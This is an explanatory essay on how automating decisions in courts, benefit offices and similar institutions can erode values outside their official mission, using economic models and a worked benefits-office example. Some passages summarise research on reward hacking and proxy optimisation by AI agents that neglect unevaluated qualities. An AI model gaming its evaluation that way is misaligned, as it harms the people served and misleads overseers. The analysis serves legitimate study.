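# How Automating an Institution's Decisions Can Erode Values Outside Its Official Mission

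## What institutions value besides their official mission

Courts, benefit offices, schools and hospitals exist for stated purposes, but the people who work in them also act on other values. Judges go easier on the young, for example, and clerks let people finish their stories. Much of this rests on habit and judgement rather than written instructions. When an institution automates these decisions, someone has to specify what the software should do, and the stated purpose is usually the easiest part to specify. A common worry is that the software will be built to serve only that purpose.

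Suppose a claimant at a disability benefits office has missed the deadline for returning a form and comes to the counter, plainly confused by the questions. An officer grants two more weeks and spends half an hour patiently going through the form with the claimant. This helps the office pay the right amount to the people entitled to it, because a complete form makes a wrong refusal less likely. It also gives the claimant a chance to explain, and the claimant may go home thinking that the office treats people fairly. The claimant would still have received this patience and the chance to explain, and might still think the office fair, even if the completed form led to the same refusal as the half-empty one. No measure of payment accuracy would reflect these benefits.

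### Terms

An institution's *official mission* is the purpose its founders gave it and its overseers formally judge it by. For the benefits office, that is correct and timely payment. Any other value the institution serves is a *secondary value*, such as claimants' trust in the office. Secondary values include two overlapping kinds. A *corollary value* follows from how staff carry out the mission. For example, officers interview claimants face to face to get the facts, and the interview also gives claimants a hearing. An *implicit value* is one that staff act on although no rule or plan states it, such as forgiving the first late form from someone recently bereaved. The hearing is also an implicit value if officers care about it and nobody has written it down.

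It can be hard to tell which values fall outside an institution's official mission. Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, points out that the statutes behind US regulators rarely define a core mission, and that what people call the core mission usually covers only some of an agency's legal duties. In 1934 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to make rules in the public interest or for the protection of investors, but most commentators describe its mission as protecting investors alone. They include the supervision of investment advisers, which Congress added in 1940, but exclude the policing of foreign bribery, although the Commission has enforced the bribery law vigorously. An agency can therefore have a legal duty to serve a value that it sees as peripheral to its mission.

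*Discretion* is a decision-maker's freedom to depart from a rule or recommendation in a particular case. The officer used it to grant the two weeks. *Codification* means turning judgement into explicit rules, scores or targets that software can apply. For example, the rule "allow 14 extra days if the claimant reports a hospital stay" codifies part of the officer's judgement.

An *objective function* is the formula that assigns a number to each outcome and that an automated system tries to make as high as possible. A simple one for the benefits office might be

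score = correct decisions − *w* × days of delay,

where *w* fixes how many correct decisions a day's delay is worth. The claimant's hearing does not appear, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A system that maximises this score will give up the hearing for any gain in speed or accuracy, however small. Even *w* is a political choice. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, imagines a welfare department that sends out every cheque within 24 hours. One senator is pleased, while another objects that such speed means looser checks and payments to ineligible people. Wilson sees no objective standard for settling the matter.

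A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the institution cares about. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate* gives as examples college grades for scholastic achievement, arrests for crime, and health spending for medical need. In the health case, a study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm built on spending underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care, because less is spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. The chapter adds that if the health system's goal was really to cut costs, spending was an accurate proxy and the objection is to the goal. Leaving out a secondary value is a different fault from using a bad proxy. A benefits office could measure payment accuracy perfectly and still have no measure of whether claimants got a hearing.

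### Earlier accounts of the distinction

Social scientists noticed long before machine learning that institutions do more than serve their official purpose. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) called the consequences of a practice that people intend its manifest functions, and those they neither intend nor recognise its latent functions. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which gathers a scattered group for a common activity and may strengthen the group. An observer who considers only its failure to bring rain will miss this and dismiss the ceremony as superstition. Merton found the same oversight among industrial researchers at Western Electric, who spent about two and a half years testing how lighting affected output. Output rose whether or not they changed the lighting, and they asked only later how taking part in an experiment had affected the workers' relations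 with each other.

Philip Selznick, a sociologist writing in the same year, contrasted an organisation, which is an expendable tool for a job, with an institution, which its members and the public have come to prize for itself (Besharov and Khurana, 2012, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*). Selznick wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". AcaWiki's summary of his book, *Leadership in administration*, describes the test as whether people would discard the structure once it became less efficient. If they would keep it, they value something besides its output.

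In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson distinguishes an agency's primary goal from its contextual goals, which are the other conditions it must respect while pursuing the primary one. A police force, for example, must catch criminals and also protect the rights of the people it arrests. Wilson stresses that contextual goals come largely from outside the agency, from legislatures and courts. The head of a motor vehicle registry may want service as fast as a hamburger restaurant's, but cannot hire and fire at will, must buy through open bidding, and will struggle to persuade a legislature to make one town's office better than the next town's. Government managers therefore think first about constraints rather than about profit, as a business would.

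David Rosenbloom, a scholar of public administration, developed the version of this idea that is most grounded in law. *Mission-Extrinsic Public Values as an Extension of Regime Values* (Baehler, Liu and Rosenbloom, 2014) describes values that lie outside an agency's core mission, often have a basis in law, and promote good government in general or some broad policy aim. For example, US law requires both the tax authority and the forest service to release documents, though neither was founded for that purpose. The paper distinguishes these values from "regime values", the deeper commitments that go back to a political community's founding.

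Merton, Selznick, Wilson and Rosenbloom disagree about where secondary values are found, which matters for automation because it affects who could tell a programmer about them. Contextual goals and mission-extrinsic values are mostly written in laws or court rulings, so a programmer can look them up. Selznick's values are found in members' attachments, so a programmer who asks staff what they would be sorry to lose may get a useful answer. Nobody can report a latent function, because by definition nobody has recognised it, and it may be noticed only after it is gone. Implicit values are closest to Selznick's, because staff act on them more or less knowingly. A corollary value can fall under any of the four accounts. For example, a hearing may be a legal right in one office, a source of pride in another and an unnoticed by-product in a third.

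### Four kinds of automation

*When is automated decision making legitimate* distinguishes three forms of automation, and language models have since added a fourth. Each can erode values outside an institution's official mission in a different way.

Some software, which need not involve machine learning, applies a rule that people have already written, as when an agency automates its eligibility policy for a benefit. Automation keeps the rule and applies it to everyone in the same way, which protects against arbitrary treatment, but it removes the officer's discretion. The software accepts only the facts its designers made a field for, and the results can be absurd. One assessment system for home care asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated. A human reader would have seen at once that the missing foot mattered. Mercy towards the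 bereaved claimant is also at risk, because it depends on a fact that the form never asks for. When a policy is vague, programmers have to decide what it means, and they may not notice that staff had interpreted it differently.

Other software learns to imitate past human decisions. The usual example is automated essay marking, in which a system is trained on essays that teachers have graded and assigns similar grades to new ones. Implicit values are most likely to survive in this kind of software, since nobody needs to state them. If officers regularly forgave a first late form, the pattern is in the records, and a model may pick it up. But the records contain only what somebody entered. A marking system may match teachers' grades on most essays by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, while ignoring whether the argument holds together. Corollary values are less likely to survive, because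 they were never part of the decision. For example, a system can reproduce every outcome of a benefits interview without giving applicants a chance to be heard.

Designers of predictive software choose a target outcome, find the patterns in past data that best predict it, and act on the prediction, rather than modelling the software on human decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with college admissions. A college could follow a written rule, such as admitting everyone above a certain test score who has at least one extracurricular activity. It could imitate its admissions officers' judgement by training a model on their past choices. Or it could predict each applicant's grades at the end of the first year and admit those with the highest. Admissions officers normally want other things too, such as a student body with varied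 interests, and a predictive system can include these only through the choice of target. Designers can combine several aims in a composite target, but the textbook chapter warns that such composites soon become unwieldy and rarely get much public debate.

Wang and colleagues also describe an imaginary US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of accident risk. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10 per cent more of them. Among the side effects, families can no longer plan when to buy a car, and schoolmates bully the teenagers who fail the assessment. Although nobody had designed the fixed age for these purposes, it had let everyone know when they could drive and had labelled nobody as dangerous. The example illustrates how such a loss could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

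Language-model agents are programs that read instructions and documents in ordinary language and carry out a task over many steps. An agent that handles benefit claims could read a claimant's letter about a death in the family, so the missing field is less of a problem. But its instructions contain only what the institution has written down, which leaves out implicit values. When the instructions don't cover a case, the model relies on tendencies it acquired in training. Ivey Business School's *Values and influences* (2026) reports research by the economist Joshua Foster suggesting that a model's values may not match those of the organisation using it. The model could be more or less lenient than the staff it replaces. The same article cites a Gartner survey of 250 executives from November 2025, in which 17 per cent said their organisations already used AI tools to help with decisions and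 over a quarter expected AI systems to decide and act independently of people.

### Two routes to the loss

The claim that automation erodes secondary values combines two claims. The first is that designers give the system an objective that covers only the mission, or a proxy for it, and the system then trades away whatever they left out. *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, warns managers that choosing a technical solution means implicitly choosing which values to put first.

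Values can also be lost through *organisational change*, because staff, conversations and routines carry them, and automation removes or rearranges all three. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It claims that institutions adapt and keep their legitimacy through relationships between people in defined roles, and that AI systems by their design erode those relationships. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, argue more mildly that guidance on responsible AI treats values as rules that can be written down once, while generative AI changes the organisation itself. Both papers argue for these effects without measuring them. By contrast, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes conditions under which AI could increase a bureaucracy's transparency and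 even its legitimacy.

Omission and organisational loss can each occur without the other. Suppose the benefits office keeps all its officers but requires them to follow a score that has no term for a fair hearing. The score omits a value, but the organisation stays largely intact. Suppose instead that the designers find a way to put the hearing into the score, and the office then closes its counters. Claimants get whatever the score measures, but the officer who would have noticed that the new form confuses people no longer meets any of them, so the managers never hear about it. Adding the missing value to the objective would help in the first case but do little in the second. Researchers can study omission by comparing the decisions that different objectives produce, but to study organisational loss they need to observe a workplace before and after the change.

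Institutions also neglected some of their values before they used software. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that government agencies systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. For example, the US Forest Service has to provide for both timber and wildlife, and some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Rosenbloom (2014), in *Attending to Mission-extrinsic Public Values in Performance-oriented Administrative Management*, sees a similar danger in managing by performance measures, though he thinks a "balanced scorecard", which reports several kinds of result side by side, could include the neglected values. A fair test of automation therefore compares it with what human staff actually do, which may fall well short of the values they profess.

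Some secondary values are worth losing. Favouritism towards friends and prejudice against a minority are both implicit values in the sense defined above, if staff act on them and no rule states them. Selznick's main case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South. The Authority ran its farm programme through local agencies and won powerful allies by doing so. As Besharov and Khurana recount, it ended up defending the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and opposing conservation policies it was originally meant to promote. Software that held the Authority to its founding purpose would have removed a value its staff had come to hold, and the region might have been better off.

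Other cases are harder to judge. Johnson and Zhang, whose work the textbook chapter describes, found that US housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's basic aim. The authorities seldom explained why. A system built to find the households most burdened by rent would drop the preference for veterans. Some people would see that as failing to honour a debt of gratitude, and others as ending a favour won by an interest group.

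## Economic models of an incomplete objective

Decades ago, economists studied incomplete objectives in people by asking how workers behave when their pay depends on only part of what their employer values. Computer scientists have since adapted their models to machines. These models give exact conditions under which an incomplete objective drives out whatever it omits, but we can learn whether a real office meets those conditions only by observing it.

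### Rewards for measurable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills tested. Earlier theory could not settle the dispute because it gave each worker a single task, and a bigger reward could only produce more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead modeled a worker with several tasks.

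In their simplest version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (*t*₁) and higher-order thinking (*t*₂). The school has a test of the first, with result *x* = *t*₁ + noise, and no measure at all of the second. It pays a wage of α*x* + β, where β is the fixed part and α the bonus per point. The teacher chooses the two efforts so as to maximise pay minus the personal cost of the work, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The school values both kinds of teaching and picks α knowing how the teacher will respond. If the teacher does some of each, the best bonus is

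α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. *C*₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The denominator lowers the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risky pay (*r*).

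Suppose the teacher doesn't mind risk, so *r* is 0, and *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is 0 and the school should pay a bonus of 1, the full value of the basic skills. If they compete for the teacher's energy and *C*₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If they help each other and *C*₁₂ is −0.5, it rises to 1.5. If every hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, the best bonus is 0, however accurate the test is.

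Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder hired to remodel a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous, pays attention to detail or gives helpful advice. Up to a point, the builder enjoys working and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so on a fixed wage the owner can ask for courtesy as well as speed. With any bonus for speed, an hour spent on courtesy earns the builder less than an hour spent on speed, so the builder stops being courteous. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no courtesy is worthless to the owner, so a fixed wage is best.

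The officer who spent half an hour with a confused claimant is in much the same position as the builder. The officer was on a salary, so the half-hour did not reduce their pay. With a bonus for each closed case, they could have earned more by spending that time on other cases.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes two ways to protect a task that is hard to measure. An employer can reward it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the reward for the competing task. The second way works because people have motives besides the bonus, and these count for more as the bonus shrinks. Weakening the reward would not affect software that only maximises a score. If designers halve every term in its objective function, the same option still scores highest. This difference between a clerk and a program with the same target is an inference from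 Holmström's model, which is about people.

People under strong enough pressure can behave much as the model predicts. Holmström recounts how managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured their performance daily, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Because these are well-known scandals rather than a representative sample, they don't show how often targets have this effect.

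Ordinary pay contracts also fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. In fast food, franchise holders pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they have a strong incentive to sell, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. These patterns could have other causes, and they show how firms set pay, not what happens to neglected values.

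One result in the 1991 paper favours automation. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers do best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A benefits office could follow this advice by letting software calculate payments while officers talk to claimants. But they warn that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed. Corollary values are a clear example, because an officer hears claimants out while collecting the facts. If software collects the facts instead, hearing claimants out has to become a separate job that someone agrees to pay for.

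### Savings that break no contract

Values can also disappear without competing for anyone's effort. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a prison itself and when it should hire a company. No contract can specify everything that makes a prison good. A manager can therefore put effort *e* into finding savings, and effort *i* into finding improvements, without breaching the contract. The benefit to society and the cost of running the prison are

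*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*) and *C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*),

where *c*(*e*) is the money saved, *b*(*e*) is the quality lost along with it, and β(*i*) is the value of the improvements after their cost.

In a hypothetical prison, working out a plan to hire cheaper guards takes the manager effort worth $20,000. The plan saves $100,000 a year but makes the prison less safe, a loss society values at $90,000. A private contractor would keep the saving, ignore the loss of safety and come out $80,000 ahead. Society would be $10,000 worse off, including the manager's effort. A public manager would need the government's approval, and they would have only $10,000 to share, the saving minus the loss of safety. The manager's share would be less than the $20,000 of effort, so nobody would draw up the plan.

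Public ownership also has a drawback in the model. Public employees also receive only a fraction of the gains from their good ideas, so they have fewer of them. A private prison may therefore turn out better or worse than a public one. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cut never destroys more value than it saves, so the problem in their model is a contractor who takes worthwhile cost-cutting too far.

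A department that buys a decision system is in a similar position, although the model was not written for software. Its contract may specify processing times and error rates. If the supplier removes the box in which claimants explain their circumstances, the system may run faster and still meet every term. In Hart and colleagues' framework, the key issue would be who has the right to approve that change. When officers ran the interview, a manager who cared about hearings could refuse to shorten it. After automation, the department keeps that safeguard only if it controls changes to the form and has staff who would recognize why the box mattered.

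### An objective that mentions only some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem in a way that applies directly to machines. It describes the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility, *U*, rises with each of them. The person gives a robot, meaning any automated system, a proxy objective that includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Each attribute has a minimum value, and increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. The robot changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

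By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state under this process, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in the final state some attribute the proxy omits, such as the fairness of hearings, were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. But the proxy is already at its maximum in the final state, so every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

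The theorem holds even if the robot's objective does not penalize fair hearings, because hearings use resources and add nothing to the score. It does not imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state may even be the best available, as it would be if the omitted attributes mattered very little.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below a chosen level. The first is that, whatever the level, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resources as it grows, with some further technical assumptions. The second condition is that at least one attribute the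 proxy omits can fall far enough. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

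The same formula can describe an imaginary benefits office that values money recovered, cases closed, fair hearings and public trust, none of which can fall below zero. Because the formula squares each attribute, each additional point uses more of the budget than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The office starts with little money recovered, a moderate number of closed cases, and good levels of fair hearings and public trust. It then installs a system that maximises the sum of money recovered and cases closed.

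| Stage | Money recovered | Cases closed | Fair hearing | Public trust | Measured score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system may do good at first, because the office was recovering too little money and had some slack, with squares that added up to only 92. If the system passes through the balanced state, utility reaches its maximum of 20. The score keeps rising after that point while hearings and trust decline, so a manager who watched only the score would see steady progress from 6 to 14.1.

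The last step is the most wasteful. Between the third and fourth rows, the score gains only about 0.14, while hearings and trust, which it doesn't count, each lose a whole point. The measured attributes have become so hard to increase that a small gain in them requires a large loss in the others.

The model does not determine the order in which the system makes changes, and Theorem 1 guarantees only the final outcome. A system might cut hearings before it improved anything else, and utility could then fall from the start. Because nothing in this office can go below zero, utility stops falling at 14.1, and the unlimited harm of Theorem 2 does not occur. A real office might have no such lower limit. People who have lost all trust in it may start to hide information or refuse to cooperate, which is worse than having no opinion of it.

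### The manager who cares too much

A manager whose priorities differ from the employer's might offset the harm done by an incomplete objective. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that an employer can gain by appointing such a manager. When one aim is much harder to measure than another, the best manager may be one who cares more about the hard-to-measure aim than the employer does.

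Their manager splits a single resource, such as money or time, between two activities. They call the badly measured one "impact" and the well-measured one "profits", but they also apply the model to organisations such as hospitals and universities. The manager knows things that the employer doesn't, such as which activity will be more productive this year. Bonuses encourage the manager to act on that knowledge. The share of resources that goes to impact is

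*a* = α*M* + (*b*₁*p*₁ − *b*₂*p*₂)/*c*,

where α*M* is the share the manager would choose if there were no bonuses, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the bonus rates for impact and profits, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are how strongly each measure responds to extra resources at the time. The cost to the manager of departing from that preferred share is *c*.

A strong profit bonus encourages the manager to make good use of what they know about profits, but also to shift resources away from impact. The employer could weaken the bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise, but then the manager would use that knowledge less. It could add a large bonus for impact, but the manager might then improve the measure rather than the impact. Or it could keep the strong profit bonus and appoint a manager who favours impact. In the model, if a suitable candidate is available, the manager's preference for impact and the profit bonus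 cancel out exactly on average, and the employer gets the allocation it wanted.

Suppose a ministry wants an office to spend half its time hearing claimants properly and half closing cases. The office's manager would prefer to spend 70 per cent on hearings. A bonus for closing cases lowers the average share by 20 percentage points, to the 50 per cent the ministry wanted. Under the same bonus, a neutral manager would spend only 30 per cent on hearings.

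The bias is useful because the employer measures one aim better than the other. If it measures both equally badly, it does best with a manager who shares its own priorities. Chaigneau and colleagues judge each measure by how closely it follows real results, allowing for how much the results and the measure vary. The wider the gap in quality between the two measures, the more the employer gains from a biased manager, so better measurement of impact would reduce the need for one.

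The paper is about executives and doesn't discuss automation, but it has an implication for institutions that replace people with software. The ministry's bonus for closing cases makes sense only alongside a manager who resists it. If the ministry replaced the manager with a system that maximised the same bonus, that resistance would be gone. The result would be more extreme than under the neutral manager, who is reluctant to stray from an even split. A system with no preferred split would put everything into whichever activity earned more at that moment.

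The ministry might not anticipate this. On paper, its manager had the wrong priorities and needed a bonus to keep them in check, so software that followed the ministry's targets faithfully would look like an improvement. The ministry could limit the damage by revising its targets when it switched to software. In the model, the best contract for a neutral manager has a smaller difference between the two bonuses. But the ministry would first have to realise that the manager had been making up for a flaw in the targets.

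No one knows how often real institutions rely on such people. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that hospitals tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial results. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the boards care mostly about money.

### Partial sharing and wrong weights

Few systems optimise only a score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents that have partly absorbed their designers' aims. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the designers' real aims. If *w* is the true importance of some quality and *r* is the reward for it, the agent acts as though the quality's weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* when the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)*w* when it doesn't. They prove that the agent puts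 too little effort, though not necessarily none, into qualities outside the evaluation.

They compare the outcome with the best possible allocation, not with the situation before the agent arrived. Suppose the system in the benefits office gives money and cases a weight of 1 but acts as though hearings and trust had half that weight. It ends near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19, which is below the best possible 20 but above the 18 that the office started with. If hearings and trust count for only a fifth, utility ends at 16.6. The office breaks even when they count for about 35 per cent of what they should. A language model that has absorbed enough concern for fair treatment could therefore leave the office better off, even if its instructions don't cover the subject.

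Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If the budget for checking grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of qualities that anyone evaluates shrinks towards zero. They assume that a fixed proportion of pairs raises a new issue and that checking each issue uses at least some minimum amount of the budget. This may be too pessimistic where one test covers many interactions.

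An objective can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. The agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. In general, some objective with the wrong trade-off rates will lead to a bad outcome whenever a bad outcome lies on the frontier, the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls.

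In the benefits office, an objective that included hearings and trust but gave them a tenth of their proper weight would bring utility to only 15.5. The frontier also includes the state (10, 0, 0, 0), in which the office only recovers money, so some objective that rewards all four attributes would lead to a utility of 10, which is worse than the result of leaving two of them out. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove such objectives exist, not that designers are likely to choose them. Still, an institution that responds to criticism by adding a small term for fairness may change very little.

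### Competition for resources

All the results about omitted attributes depend on a trade-off. The proof of Theorem 1 works because lowering one attribute makes room for another. Some secondary values involve no such trade-off. A plain, courteous refusal letter, for example, costs no more to send than a rude one, and software may produce it more reliably than a tired officer. The theorem gives no reason to expect such values to disappear.

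Corollary values at first complement the official mission. As long as officers gather facts by interviewing people, a push for accuracy produces more interviews and therefore more hearings. In this case *C*₁₂ is negative, so a stronger reward for the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Automation can reverse the relationship. Once the office can take the facts from tax and medical records, an interview adds little to accuracy but still takes half an hour. The value that the mission used to promote now competes with it for officers' time, although nobody's priorities have changed.

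Leniency conflicts with enforcement more directly, through the decision itself rather than through demands on staff time. An officer who forgives a late form cannot also enforce the deadline for it. An objective that counts only enforcement would therefore remove the exception even in an office with unlimited staff.

Automation may also enlarge the budget. If software let the benefits office do more with the same money, the limit on the sum of squares might rise from 100 to 162. The system would then end at (9, 9, 0, 0), and utility would return to 18, so by the formula the office would be no worse off than before. This result depends on the assumption that enough recovered money can make up for the complete loss of fair hearings. Many people would reject that assumption, especially the claimants who lost their hearings.

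### How hard the system optimises

Theorem 1 describes a system that has maximized its score, but much real software stops well short of that. In the benefits office, if the system passes through the balanced state and then lets hearings and trust decline together, utility stays above its starting level until the score reaches about 13.4, which is nine-tenths of the possible gain in score. An office that stopped at a score of 12 would have a utility of about 19.5, still higher than when it started.

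Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result of this kind about fixed objectives that score outcomes and are too simple to capture everything people want. Under their conditions, a highly capable system that maximises such an objective tends to produce worse results than a system that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences. Random behaviour is safe because doing great harm takes skill. With the right limit on its capabilities, the highly capable system produces valuable results while pursuing the same objective.

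Their theorem concerns far more powerful systems than the ones that decide benefit claims. Software that can only pay, refuse or ask for another document has few ways to raise its score at the expense of anything else. Software that applies a written rule isn't optimising at all. Marklund and colleagues also distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that judge actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate people. Their result covers only the first kind, so it does not apply to the essay marker that copies teachers' grades.

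Language-model agents are a closer match, because an agent that can rewrite forms, schedule appointments and decide whom to contact has many more ways to raise a score. An institution can also do the optimising itself with fairly simple software. If managers adjust a threshold every quarter and keep whichever setting closes the most cases, the office will move towards the final row of the table over several years, even though no version of the program was capable of much. Setting minimum levels for the omitted values, or regularly revising the objective, could interrupt this process.

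### How well people served the values before

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm and finds Theorem 2 unsatisfactory in two ways. The theorem does not show that a given office will end up worse off than it started, since a floor under the omitted values may prevent that. Its first condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can still do harm in that case.

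Neth shows that the starting point can determine whether optimizing an incomplete proxy raises or lowers utility. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of two values, happiness and beauty. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness always leads to the same state, with a utility of about 4.25. A world that starts with 2 of each value (a utility of 4) therefore gains slightly, and one that starts with 3 of each (a utility of 6) loses.

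Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted value is above its minimum today and every possible state with that value at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a precise number for each. The guarantee applies only to the long run, and Neth acknowledges that any conclusion about the short run would require stronger assumptions.

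The benefits office meets the condition. Without fair hearings, the highest utility it could get from the other three values is 17.3, less than the 18 it started with. A different office might not meet it. If Biber is right that agencies systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure, some offices will have neglected hearings long before they automate. In an office that starts at (5, 6, 1, 1), for example, officers already rush claimants through and few people trust the result. The same system, with the same incomplete objective, would raise that office's utility from 13 to 14.1.

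## Arguments about why secondary values are hard to write down

The economic models assume that an objective leaves some values out. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have suggested four reasons why adding the missing values may not work, for example when a benefits office writes "give every claimant a fair hearing" into its specification. The value may be vague, it may conflict with other values without any agreement on how much of one to give up for another, staff may know it only through practice, or people may agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, defining a vague value precisely can break an agreement that depended on leaving the purpose open.

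### Vague values

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous, because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. "Tall" is vague, because it has one meaning but there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. A definition can remove ambiguity, but it often leaves vagueness. Suppose the benefits office tells its officers to take extra care with vulnerable claimants. Managers could specify that "vulnerable" means ill, rather than poor or frightened, but someone would still have to decide whether mild depression counts. Officers can leave that question until such a claimant arrives, while a programmer writing a rule has to answer it in advance.

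A goal in ordinary language can leave much unsaid, but a machine-learning problem must be fully defined, including what to predict, how to measure it and how to score errors. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (Nyrup, 2022) describes the choices this requires, using an example from Passi and Barocas in which a company wants software to pick out good job applicants. Teamwork is part of being a good employee, but it is hard to measure. Managers could rate CVs for it, but their ratings would be unreliable and might reproduce social biases. Sales figures are easy to measure but cover only part of what the company wants. The designers may have to choose between poor predictions of the right quality and good predictions of a narrower one.

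A sharp definition can also hide that a case was doubtful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Blank and Osofsky's study of the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer with unusual circumstances gets a definite answer and may learn only later that the courts disagree about it.

### Conflicts with no exchange rate

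Values can be clear and still conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. The chatbot is supposed to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce their anxiety. If it lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, it may be accurate but is unlikely to calm the user. If it tells the user to relax and get some sleep, it may miss a serious illness. The best answer depends on how much weight each principle should get, which a list of principles doesn't specify.

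Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who contrasted rules, which either apply or don't, with principles, which people must weigh against each other. The benefits office's deadline is a rule. "Be considerate to the bereaved" and "treat everyone alike" are principles, and the office can adopt both without deciding whether a death in the family justifies two extra weeks or two extra months. To set a weight such as *w* in its objective function, the office has to make that decision in advance for every case.

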